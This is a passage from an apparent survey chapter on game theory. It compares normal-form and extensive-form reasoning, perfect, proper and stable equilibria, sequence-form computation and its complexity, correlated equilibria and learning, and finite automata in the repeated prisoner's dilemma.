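| **Stop** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Go on, up** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Go on, down** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

In the two-step tree, player 1 first decides whether to go on. If player 1 does, player 2 sees this, and then both choose simultaneously, player 1 between up and down and player 2 between left and right. Up is better for player 1 than down whatever player 2 does, so player 2 should choose left, and player 1 should go on and get 3.

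In the one-step tree, player 1 chooses among all three rows at once, and player 2 learns only whether player 1 stopped. No subgame begins after "go on", because player 1 has already picked up or down and player 2 doesn't know which. Subgame perfection therefore rules out no Nash equilibria, so "stop" with "right" is subgame perfect.

This equilibrium is even a sequential equilibrium, a stronger requirement introduced by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. They assign each information set a belief about which point in the set the game has reached, and require every player to choose optimally given those beliefs. Player 2 can justify "right" by believing that player 1 went down, although player 1 never has a reason to do that.

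### The case for the table

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, hold that the reduced table contains all that ideally rational players need. In their view, a player who would go on in the two-step tree but stop in the one-step tree is reacting to how the problem is drawn. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, compare this to framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same information when it is presented differently.

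Kohlberg and Mertens shrink the table further than merging plans with identical payoffs would. They also delete any plan that has the same payoffs as a mixture of other plans, as Govindan and Wilson (2004) explain in *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*. For example, adding the option "let a coin decide between C and D" to the prisoner's dilemma would gain the players nothing, because they can already toss a coin themselves.

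Kohlberg and Mertens keep the reasoning behind game trees. They list three conditions for a satisfactory solution: it should respect backward induction, survive the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, and depend only on the reduced table. Backward induction is difficult to get from the table because it relies on the order of moves, which the table does not record.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten insist on working with the game tree in their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria. *The normal form is not sufficient* disputes the traditional defence of the normal form, that players lose nothing by settling their plans at the start. Roger Myerson attributes this defence to von Neumann and Morgenstern. It assumes that players stick to their plans, so defenders of the normal form need a test of plans that also covers what players would want to do later.

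### Perfect and proper equilibrium

The best-known tests of this kind assume that players make small mistakes, so every history can occur. Selten introduced perfect equilibrium for trees in 1975. The version for tables is as follows.

A combination σ of mixed strategies is a **normal-form perfect equilibrium** if there is a sequence σ(1), σ(2), … that converges to σ and satisfies two conditions. Every plan has positive probability in every term of the sequence, and each player's strategy in σ is a best reply to the others' strategies in every term.

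*Threat* fails this test. If player 2 opens with D or P with any positive probability, player 1 does strictly better with *No threat*.

But "stop" with "right" passes this test. Suppose player 1 means to stop but goes up by mistake with probability 0.001 and down with probability 0.002. Right is then better for player 2, because it yields 1 after the likelier mistake. If both probabilities shrink to zero in this ratio, the sequence meets the definition. Perfection allows any pattern of mistakes, even one in which worse mistakes are more common than milder ones.

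Myerson ruled out such patterns in 1978. For a number ε between 0 and 1, call a combination of mixed strategies ε-proper if every plan has positive probability and, whenever plan s yields a player less than plan s′ against the others' strategies,

probability of s ≤ ε × probability of s′

**Proper equilibrium.** A combination of mixed strategies is proper if it is the limit of ε-proper combinations as ε goes to zero.

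If player 2 almost always chooses right, player 1 gets 2 from stopping, about 0 from going up and about −1 from going down. A proper equilibrium therefore requires down to be far less likely than up. This means that if player 1 doesn't stop, player 1 nearly always goes up, so player 2 should choose left. "Stop" with "right" is therefore not proper, and we can show this using only the table.

The argument extends to every tree with perfect recall that has the given table. Take such a tree and an ε-proper combination of strategies. Let h be an information set of player 1, and let W(h) be the total probability of player 1's plans that allow h. Every plan has positive probability, so the game reaches h with positive probability.

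Suppose s allows h but does not continue optimally from there. Let s′ be the plan that continues optimally from h and otherwise agrees with s. The game may reach h, so s′ yields strictly more than s. The probability of s is therefore at most ε times that of s′. Since s′ also allows h, the probability of s is at most ε × W(h).

If player 1 has K plans, those that continue badly from h have a total probability of at most K × ε × W(h). Once the game has reached h, player 1 therefore continues badly with probability at most K × ε, which goes to zero as ε does. In the limit, every player behaves optimally at every information set, including those that the game never reaches in equilibrium.

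Allowing for mistakes also recovers the information that reduced plans leave out. If a player's plan opens with cooperation, mistakes still give a small probability to plans that open with defection, and those plans specify how the player continues after defecting.

Govindan and Wilson credit Kohlberg and Mertens with the result that a proper equilibrium induces a sequential equilibrium in every tree with the same table. In 1984, Eric van Damme proved the stronger result that the induced behaviour is quasi-perfect, meaning that at each information set players allow for small mistakes by others but not for their own later mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call his result a major advance.

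It matters whether players ignore their own later mistakes. In Selten's version of perfect equilibrium for game trees, players allow for these mistakes, so a player may choose a dominated strategy for fear of making a mistake with a better one. Govindan and Wilson cite a game by Mertens in which all of Selten's perfect equilibria consist of weakly dominated strategies, and none is quasi-perfect. Pimienta and Shen report Mertens's view that quasi-perfection is the better concept, because quasi-perfect equilibria are also perfect in the table.

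The converse of van Damme's theorem is false. Hillas, in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, gives a table with an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every tree with that table but is not proper. Properness is therefore sufficient for sensible behaviour in every tree with the same table, but somewhat stricter than necessary.

The definition gives every plan a positive probability, which is impossible in a repeated game that has no last round and uncountably many plans. Subgame perfection does not have this problem because it refers to histories.

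### Sets of equilibria that survive every mistake

A proper equilibrium has to be robust to only one suitable sequence of mistakes. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution that is robust to all small mistakes. Often no single equilibrium is, so they select sets of equilibria. Roughly, a set is stable if the game still has an equilibrium close to the set after any sufficiently small mistakes are added.

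In the game with P, suppose each player uses *Threat* with probability p and otherwise *No threat*. A player who always defects against this gets 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p, which is no more than 4 if p is at least 1/2. This gives a range of equilibria in which the players cooperate in round one. If both players must use every plan with some tiny probability, *No threat* becomes strictly better than *Threat*. Both players then use *Threat* as little as possible, so defecting in round one gives a higher payoff. The new game has no equilibrium near the range, so the whole range is unstable.

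Kohlberg and Mertens prove that every game has at least one stable set. But Govindan and Wilson point out that some of these sets contain no backward-induction equilibrium, and Mertens changed the definition in 1989 to fix this.

In a 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson derive the repaired version from principles that don't refer to stability. Every solution must contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of any tree with the given table, and adding strategically irrelevant strategies or irrelevant players must not change the solutions. For trees with perfect recall and no coincidental relations among the payoffs, any theory that satisfies these principles selects only outcomes stable in Mertens's sense. They would have preferred to assume only sequential equilibrium, but their proof needs quasi-perfection, which is a stronger assumption.

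This is good evidence that backward induction and independence from the tree are compatible, but it doesn't persuade anyone who rejects independence from the tree.

### Reading histories off the table

Even if information sets matter, the normal form may still contain them. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) look for a property they call strategic independence, which roughly means that a player can make one decision separately from their other decisions.

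The eight-by-eight table of the two-round prisoner's dilemma has this property. Under the plan C-CC, player 1 cooperates in both rounds whatever player 2 does, and under C-DD, player 1 cooperates first and then defects whatever player 2 does. A third plan, C-CD, has the same payoffs as C-CC against every opponent who opens with cooperation, and the same payoffs as C-DD against every opponent who opens with defection. Player 1 can therefore choose a reply to defection as if already knowing that player 2 had defected. In the tree, player 1 does know this, and the pattern in the payoffs reflects that information set.

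Mailath and colleagues use such patterns to define information sets and subgames for tables, and then to define versions of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium that don't require a tree. They do the same for forward induction, which means interpreting a surprising move as deliberate. In the one-step tree above, a player 2 who reasons this way concludes that player 1 went up, because only going up could have given player 1 more than stopping.

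For some tables, no game tree displays all of the table's patterns as real information. *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a tree to exist, and an algorithm that finds one whenever it does.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger raise a different problem. Two cells of a table may have equal payoffs because their plans produce the same play, or by coincidence. Such coincidences are common in the two-round prisoner's dilemma. The players get (4, 4) whether they cooperate and then defect, defect and then cooperate, or take turns exploiting each other, so someone who has only the payoffs can't tell which they did.

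### Keeping the plays as well as the payoffs

We can avoid these coincidences by writing the play in each cell instead of its payoffs. In *Behavioral equivalence of extensive game structures*, Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2020) call two trees behaviourally equivalent if their tables of this kind are the same apart from the names of plans and plays. They prove that this holds exactly when we can turn one tree into the other by interchanging and coalescing moves. Adding superfluous buttons changes the table, because pressing a different button gives a different play.

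By this stricter standard, the one-shot game is not behaviourally equivalent to the repeated game, although the payoffs are the same. The two-round prisoner's dilemma has 64 pairs of reduced plans but only 16 plays. If the players instead chose among their eight plans once and simultaneously, each of the 64 pairs would be a different outcome.

However, the stricter standard does not settle the dispute in favour of the trees. The one-step and two-step trees with "stop" are behaviourally equivalent, because coalescing turns one into the other, but they have different subgame perfect equilibria. So anyone who accepts behavioural equivalence as the right standard has to agree with Kohlberg and Mertens that, in this example, subgame perfection depends on something irrelevant.

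Even interchanging moves may matter. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni remark that only a player who moves first can fear being spied on. If the rules exclude spying, an ideally rational player who trusts the rules has no reason to fear it. Real players may be less trusting, which is a reason to distinguish the claim about ideal players from predictions about people.

The distinction matters in the laboratory, where experimenters often ask people for a reduced plan instead of letting them play move by move. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (2026) examines a model of limited reasoning in which the simplest players choose at random and slightly more sophisticated players reply to them. In one example, player 1 can take 2 for certain or let player 2 make up to two choices in a row. In the second case, player 1 gets 7 if player 2 chooses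 c and then a, and nothing otherwise.

If player 2 chooses at random at each step, the chance of c and then a is 1/4. Letting player 2 move is then worth 7/4, so player 1 takes the 2. But player 2 has only three reduced plans, because the second choice never arises without c. If player 2 picks one of these three at random, the chance is 1/3 and letting player 2 move is worth 7/3, so merging equivalent plans reverses the prediction and player 1 lets player 2 move. Battigalli shows that the model gives the same answers for the tree and for the full table, and that the difference comes only from how the simplest players randomise.

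The difference does not arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, because every reduced plan replaces the same number of full plans. It therefore doesn't matter which list the simplest players draw from.

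## Computing solutions without listing the plans

We can find equilibria of a repeated game without listing plans, either by working with the individual moves in the game's tree or by solving one round at a time. The sequence form takes the first approach by replacing plans with the sequences of moves that a player can make, and its size grows only in proportion to the tree.

Several researchers found this idea independently. I. V. Romanovskii published it in Russian in 1962, but researchers writing in English long overlooked his paper, according to Bernhard von Stengel and colleagues. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) and von Stengel (1996) developed the version now in use.

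### Sequences and their probabilities

A sequence lists a player's own moves on the path to some point in the game tree, together with the histories at which the player makes them. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, player 1 has eleven sequences. One is empty, two contain only an opening action, and eight contain an opening action and a reply to one of player 2's two first-round actions, such as "cooperate, then defect after CD".

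The realisation probability of a sequence is the probability that the player makes all its moves if the other players do their part in the histories concerned. Write x(a) for the probability of opening with a, and x(h, a) for the probability of the sequence that ends with action a after history h. For player 1 these numbers satisfy

x(C) + x(D) = 1

x(CC, C) + x(CC, D) = x(C)

x(CD, C) + x(CD, D) = x(C)

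and two similar equations for the histories DC and DD, with x(D) on the right. In general, the probabilities of a sequence's continuations at any history sum to the probability of the sequence itself. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations come from some mixed strategy, and two mixed strategies with the same numbers are equivalent.

The mixture that illustrated Kuhn's theorem puts probability 1/2 on tit-for-tat and 1/4 each on C-DD and D-DD. It gives x(C) = 3/4, x(CC, C) = 1/2 and x(CC, D) = 1/4. Only tit-for-tat and C-DD allow the history CD, and both defect after it, so x(CD, C) = 0 and x(CD, D) = 3/4. These are the weights from the theorem's proof.

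Behaviour strategies are just as compact, but they make payoffs awkward to work with. The probability of the play (CC, CD) is a product of four behaviour probabilities, two for each player, so the expected payoff is not linear in either player's unknowns. With realisation probabilities, the probability of this play is x(CC, C) × y(CC, D), where y is player 2's counterpart of x, so the expected payoff is linear in one player's unknowns when the other's are fixed.

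The table below compares the two descriptions for the prisoner's dilemma. Its third column counts the payoff entries the sequence form needs, one for each play.

| Rounds | Sequences per player | Payoff entries | Reduced plans per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 43 | 64 | 128 |
| 4 | 171 | 256 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 683 | 1,024 | 2.1 × 10^9 |

For two rounds the sequence form is slightly longer than the list of reduced plans, but from three rounds on it is shorter. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* gives the example of a simplified poker game by Kuhn, in which a player has 13 information sets with two moves at each. The player has 2^13 = 8,192 plans but only 27 sequences.

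### A linear program for zero-sum games

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and the sequence form turns a two-player zero-sum game into one.

von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, derives the program by first holding player 2's strategy y fixed. Finding player 1's best reply is then a linear program in x. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value and one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here the dual has an unknown u(h) for each of player 1's information sets. It stands for what player 1 can still get from h onwards, multiplied by the probability that player 2's moves lead there. The dual remains linear if we also treat y as unknown and let player 2 choose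 it to make player 1's total as small as possible.

The two-round coin match from the discussion of existence proofs is small enough to do by hand. Two heads give player 1 two points, two tails give one point, and player 1 wins with at least two points in total. H and T stand for heads and tails, with player 1's coin first in each history. Player 2 minimises u, player 1's chance of winning, subject to these constraints:

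| Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|
| u ≥ u(HH) + u(HT) | Player 1 may open with heads |
| u ≥ u(TH) + u(TT) | Player 1 may open with tails |
| u(HH) ≥ y(H) | After two heads, player 1 has already won |
| u(HT) ≥ y(HT, H) and u(TH) ≥ y(TH, H) | With no points, player 1 needs two heads |
| u(TT) ≥ y(TT, H) and u(TT) ≥ y(TT, T) | With one point, any match is enough |

Player 2's probabilities must also be non-negative and satisfy the sequence equations, such as y(H) + y(T) = 1 and y(TT, H) + y(TT, T) = y(T). Player 2 can set y(HT, H) and y(TH, H) to zero by showing tails whenever player 1 has no points, and does best to toss a fair coin after TT. The first two constraints then become u ≥ y(H) and u ≥ y(T)/2. The smallest u that satisfies both is 1/3, the value we found earlier by working backwards, and it requires y(H) = 1/3 and y(T) = 2/3.

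In general, let A contain player 1's payoff for every pair of sequences that ends the game, and let Ex = e and Fy = f be the two players' sequence equations. The program is

minimise e·u subject to Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f and y ≥ 0

where Eᵀ is E with rows and columns exchanged. The dual of this whole program gives player 1's optimal strategy. Since the two programs have the same optimal value, the minimax theorem follows without a fixed point, a connection that von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed in the late 1940s.

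### Following a path to an equilibrium

In a game that is not zero-sum, each player's strategy must be a best reply to the other's. For two players, this adds the condition that every sequence either has probability zero or is part of a best reply. These either-or conditions turn the task into a linear complementarity problem, which is harder to solve than a linear program.

Von Stengel and colleagues find an equilibrium by following a path. They choose a starting strategy for each player and let both players reply to a mixture of the starting and current strategies. At first the starting strategies have all the weight. The algorithm then changes one probability at a time so that the replies remain optimal, until the starting strategies have no weight and the players are replying only to each other. The weight on the starting strategies can rise along the way. In a small worked example, it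 falls from 1 to 9/16, rises to 60/77 and then falls to zero. If the starting strategies give every move a positive probability, the resulting equilibrium is normal-form perfect.

They compared this method with the same procedure applied to the reduced table, using the turn-taking games whose plans we counted earlier, with random payoffs between 1 and 100. These are the average times on their computer:

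| Moves in each play | Endpoints of the tree | Reduced table, seconds | Sequence form, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 128 | 25.4 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 256 | too large to store | 49.8 |
| 9 | 512 | too large to store | 464.3 |

The table is faster for the smaller games because each step can replace a whole plan, while a step in the sequence form changes one move. With six moves, the table needed about 15 steps and the sequence form 94. But each step in the table updates a matrix that grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

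Doubling the tree made the sequence-form calculation about eight times slower. Each further round of the prisoner's dilemma quadruples the tree, so if the trend continued, it would make the calculation about 64 times slower. The calculation took 50 seconds for a tree the size of a four-round game, so five rounds would take nearly an hour and six rounds more than two days. Modern computers are faster, but each further round would still multiply the time by the same factor.

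In the experiments on games with nine moves, 100 random starting points led to 99 different equilibria per game on average, but these produced only about 22 different distributions over plays. Equilibria with the same distribution differed only in what players would do after histories that never occur.

The path always leads to an equilibrium, but in specially constructed games it can be exponentially long. PPAD is a class of search problems for which path arguments of this kind guarantee a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in the class, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any of these hardest problems.

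Equilibria without randomisation are easier to find when there are no chance moves. For two players with perfect recall, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen show in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* how to list every play that such equilibria produce, in time proportional to the size of the tree. A play belongs on the list if, whenever one player departs from it, the other can hold that player to no more than the play would have given. In the two-round game with the extra action P, cooperating and then defecting is on the list, because the threat of P holds a player who defects early to 3 instead of 4. The threat is not credible, but a Nash equilibrium does not require credible threats.

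### Players who forget

The sequence form relies on perfect recall, because all points in an information set must follow the same sequence of the player's own moves. Without perfect recall, we can no longer write the problem as a linear program, and the problem itself is hard. Hansen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful player can achieve a given expected payoff with a behaviour strategy, even if there are no other players and no chance moves.

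Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all m clauses in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. This is a standard NP-hard problem.

The player first selects a clause by moving left or right, twice for each binary digit of the clause's number, but cannot tell how many moves they have already made. Left-right stands for 0 and right-left for 1. If the two moves are the same, the game ends with payoff 0. Because the player must use the same probabilities at every move, both orders are equally likely, and so are all clauses. The chance of getting through this stage is at most 1/m, which the player achieves by tossing a fair coin at each move.

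The player then sets the clause's three variables, and gets 1 if the clause holds. At each decision, the player knows which variable to set but not which clause it belongs to. The expected payoff can therefore reach 1/m only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. Anyone who could quickly tell whether 1/m is achievable could solve the puzzle.

Even writing down the best strategy can be a problem. In another of their games, the player makes three moves and cannot tell them apart. Going left with probability p gives an expected payoff of −2p^3 − (1−p)^3, which is highest at p = √2 − 1, an irrational number. But the best plan without randomisation is easy to find, since the player can check each endpoint of the tree in turn.

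### Perfect and proper equilibria

With more than two players, the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear because they contain products of several players' probabilities. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, find perfect equilibria of such games by following smooth curves. Their method requires every sequence to have a small positive probability, adds a term to the payoffs that keeps the probabilities away from their limits, and gradually removes both the requirement and the term.

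Hou and colleagues tested three versions of the method on 20 random games for each setting. In one type of game, three players took turns and every play had the same length. The best version solved all the games with seven moves and two actions at each move. With eight moves, which give 256 plays, as many as four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, it exceeded its time or step limit and so failed on 20% of the games. With four moves, it failed on 25% of the games when players had five actions and on 80% when they had six. They write that this version never failed, but their results table contradicts this.

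Proper equilibria are harder to compute, because their definition compares the payoffs of all plans. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, compare sequences instead. They assign each sequence the highest payoff the player could get from any plan containing it. If one sequence has a lower payoff than another, its probability must be at most ε times the other's. They prove that as ε goes to zero, this gives exactly the proper equilibria of the table of plans. In their largest test games, with about 700 unknowns, one of the two programs failed on one game in twenty and the other failed on all of them.

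Very small probabilities can be a further obstacle. If a player strictly ranks all 32,768 reduced plans for four rounds and ε is 1/2, the worst plan has a probability of at most 2^(−32,767). *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) notes that writing down even one best reply of this kind may take exponentially many bits. The paper avoids this by calculating the exact limit without first finding such a reply, and shows that the problem is in PPAD for two players.

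Miltersen and Sørensen gave a polynomial-time algorithm for normal-form proper equilibria of two-player zero-sum game trees in 2008. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives one for a different version of properness, which ranks a player's actions at each information set instead of ranking whole plans.

### One round at a time

The size of the sequence form grows linearly with the size of the game tree, but the tree of a repeated game grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has 699,051 sequences for ten rounds, about 7.3 × 10^11 for twenty and about 10^60 for a hundred. To solve long games, we have to use the fact that the same stage game is played in every round.

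After any two histories of the same length, the players face the same remaining game, apart from payoffs they have already collected. So we can work backwards with one small matrix for each number of remaining rounds, instead of one for each history. A hundred-round prisoner's dilemma requires a hundred two-by-two matrices.

This also works if rounds are linked, provided a short summary of the past is enough. In the coin match, only the score matters. Let V(t, k) be player 1's chance of winning with t rounds left and k points still needed. It is 1 if k is zero or less, and 0 if points are still needed but no rounds are left. Otherwise it is the value of

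| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | V(t−1, k−2) | V(t−1, k) |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | V(t−1, k) | V(t−1, k−1) |

This gives V(2, 2) = 1/3, as before. With a third round, V(3, 2) = 23/39, or about 0.59. A match of a hundred rounds in which player 1 needs 60 points requires solving at most 6,000 matrices, although it has more than 10^59 histories.

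In a zero-sum game, a single number summarises each remaining game. Other games may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the players can reward or punish past actions through their choice of which one to play next. If we keep only one equilibrium for each number of remaining rounds, we lose every equilibrium that relies on these rewards and punishments. Working backward also requires a last round to start from, which some repeated games don't have.

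Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti solved both problems in papers of 1986 and 1990 by calculating with sets of payoffs. Let W be a set of payoff combinations that the players might expect from the next round onwards. A combination v belongs to the set B(W) if the players can choose stage-game actions a, possibly at random, and attach a member w of W to each outcome of the round, so that

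1. v is the expected value of (1−d) × (current payoffs) + d × w, and
2. no player can raise their own part of this total by changing their action in the current round.

The set of subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs is the largest bounded set W for which B(W) = W. This characterisation has two practical uses.

If every member of W is also in B(W), then every member of W is an equilibrium payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, let W contain only (3, 3) and (1, 1). The players can support (1, 1) by defecting now and expecting (1, 1) whatever happens. They can support (3, 3) by cooperating now and expecting (3, 3) after CC and (1, 1) after anything else. A player who defects instead gets 4(1−d) + d, which is at most 3 if d is at least 1/3. So patient players can cooperate, and the proof uses two payoff pairs and no plans. We can recover the plan *Anyone* by recording which pair applies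 after each history.

We can also start with a set large enough to contain all possible payoffs and apply B repeatedly. Suppose d = 0.15, and start with every pair of payoffs between 0 and 4. Defecting gains a player 0.85 in the current round, while the other player's response can lower that player's payoff by at most 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, so both players must defect. After one pass, all remaining payoffs lie between 0.85 and 1.45, and after a second, between about 0.98 and 1.07. The sets shrink to the single pair (1, 1), so players this impatient cannot cooperate in any subgame perfect equilibrium.

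Mertens and Parthasarathy's existence proof for games with a changing state works with sets of payoffs in the same way. The main difficulty in a computer program is storing the sets, whose shapes can be irregular. If the players also observe a random public signal in every round, the sets are convex, and for two players a program can approximate them by polygons.

### Two players and three

If players care about their long-run average payoff, the folk theorem suggests an even shorter calculation. Michael Littman and Peter Stone turned it into a polynomial-time algorithm for two players that needs only the stage game as input, and published it in full in 2005.

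The algorithm first calculates each player's minimax level with a linear program. It then looks for a combination of stage-game outcomes whose average payoff to each player is above that player's minimax level. If it finds one, the players cycle through these outcomes, and each punishes the other for leaving the cycle. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax levels are (1, 1), and the players can simply repeat CC. Littman and Stone show that if no such combination exists, an equilibrium of the stage game is easy to find, and the players can play it in every round.

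So for two players, finding an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game is easier than finding one of the stage game, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. Repetition helps because threats can sustain an equilibrium without the precisely balanced probabilities that a one-shot equilibrium may need.

This advantage disappears with a third player. Players 1 and 2 have to randomise independently to hold player 3 to the minimax level, so player 3's expected payoff contains products of their probabilities and the linear program no longer works. Christian Borgs and co-authors prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that even approximating this level is NP-hard.

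Borgs and co-authors show that finding an equilibrium is hard too, even for a program that does not need to know the minimax levels. A polynomial-time method for infinitely repeated games with three players would also solve one-shot games with two players, and hence every problem in PPAD. The folk theorem remains true for three players, but it does not provide a fast general method for finding equilibria, although the punishments are obvious in particular games, such as a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

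### Advising a plan or advising a move

In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced a solution in which an adviser helps the players coordinate. The adviser draws a combination of plans at random, from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their part. If no player can gain by disobeying, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' plans are drawn independently.

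An adviser in a one-shot game can give advice only once, but in a game with several rounds the adviser can reveal the whole plan at the start or one move at a time. Researchers call the first version normal-form correlated equilibrium and the second extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008. In the second version, the adviser still draws complete plans before the game, but tells players each move only when they reach the history where it applies, and stops advising a player who disobeys.

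The following game shows why the timing matters. Round one is the prisoner's dilemma. In round two, each player chooses left or right. The payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose left, (1, 4) if both choose right, and (0, 0) otherwise.

Suppose the adviser tells both players to cooperate in round one. If they do, the adviser tosses a fair coin and tells both to go left or both to go right. If only one of them defected, the adviser tells the other to choose the side that is worse for the defector. A player who obeys expects 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. A player who defects in round one gets 4 and then at most 1, for a total of at most 5, so both obey.

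Now suppose the adviser has to reveal whole plans before round one. If player 1 is told to go right after cooperation, obeying will yield at most 3 + 1 = 4. Defecting in round one yields 4 at once, and player 1 can expect at least another 4/5 in round two by choosing the better side, so player 1 defects. For the same reason, player 2 defects if told to go left. To avoid both problems, the adviser would always have to send player 1 left and player 2 right, which gives them nothing in round two. Therefore no advice about whole plans can make both players cooperate for certain. Advice about one move at a time can, because the players don't learn the result of the coin toss before round one, when it would tempt one of them to defect.

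An adviser who recommends single moves can achieve everything that one who recommends whole plans can, because players who know less have fewer opportunities to disobey profitably. The example shows that the reverse is false.

### How hard correlated equilibria are to find

Move-by-move advice is also easier to calculate. *On the Outcome Equivalence of Extensive-Form and Behavioral Correlated Equilibria* (2024) contrasts it with plan-level advice and lists as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the latter.

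Cheval, Horn and colleagues (November 2026) answered part of this question in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. They derived their results with help from the AI model GPT Astra 6.2. They prove that the problem is in PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall. Their algorithm finds an equilibrium that uses relatively few combinations of plans, at most about the square of the game's size. Finding an equilibrium with so few combinations is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even for two players. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore remains possible only if it may use more combinations, or if every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

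Finding the best correlated equilibrium, for instance the one with the highest total payoff, is a different problem. For two players without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges gave a polynomial algorithm for move-by-move advice, but the problem can be NP-hard with chance moves. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) extends the polynomial-time result to games where both players observe the chance moves. Both results cover two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring, though the running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree.

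With plan-level advice and more players, the best equilibrium is much harder to find. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any correlated equilibrium reaches a given payoff. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and so includes all of NP. The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game given as a table, but in a game tree it is harder to find, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

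### Learning over all plans at once

Players can also approach an equilibrium by learning as they play the whole T-round game many times. After each play, a player multiplies the weight of every plan by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff the plan would have earned, then draws the next plan with probabilities proportional to these weights.

Done literally, this means updating every plan, but the player can get the same result from the tree. A plan's expected payoff is a sum of contributions from the moves it prescribes, so its weight is a product of factors w(h, a), one for each of those moves. Let K(h) be the total weight of all ways of continuing after history h. Then

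K(h) = sum over a of [ w(h, a) × product over b of K(h followed by (a, b)) ]

where a is the player's own action, b runs over the other player's actions, and K is 1 after the last round. The probability of choosing a after h is its term in the sum divided by K(h). For three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the player calculates 21 such sums instead of updating 128 plans. If all the factors are 1, K(∅) is 2 for one round, 8 for two and 128 for three, because the formula is then the recursion that counts reduced plans.

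Gabriele Farina, Chung-Wei Lee, Haipeng Luo and Christian Kroer published a method of this kind for game trees in 2022. In *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) use similar exponential weights to select a perfect equilibrium. In their model, players choose better plans more often, and this preference gradually strengthens until the players reach the equilibrium. Hou and colleagues prove that they can trace this process using sequences alone.

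In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of players who learn with exponential weights approach optimal ones. In other games, average play approaches a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. To reach a plan-level correlated equilibrium, it must also be true that no player could have done better by replacing one particular plan with another every time they used it. With so many plans, this looks much harder to learn.

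In 2024 Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein found a learning method that needs a number of playings that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of plans. With two actions, that logarithm is at most proportional to the number of histories, so for any fixed error the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But the power rises as the permitted error shrinks, so high accuracy requires a great deal of computation.

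## Games in which only simple plans are allowed

The methods above leave every plan available and avoid listing them. The other way to deal with the size of the normal form is to allow only simple plans, since almost all plans for a long game are too complicated for anyone to carry out. The resulting one-shot game is smaller, but its equilibria may be very different from those of the full game.

### Plans that need only a few states

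The usual definition of a simple plan comes from computer science. A finite automaton for a player has

1. a finite set of states,
2. a start state,
3. an action rule, which assigns an action to each state, and
4. a transition rule, which determines the next state from the current one and the other players' latest actions.

Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) describes automata for several familiar plans. Always cooperating takes one state. Tit-for-tat takes two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It starts in the cooperating state, and after each round it moves to the state that matches the other player's last action. Permanent retaliation has the same two states and also starts by cooperating, but it never leaves the defecting state. This automaton serves for both *Anyone* and *Opponent*, because it reads only the other player's actions and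 so carries out a reduced plan. Punishing each defection for three rounds and then cooperating again takes four states.

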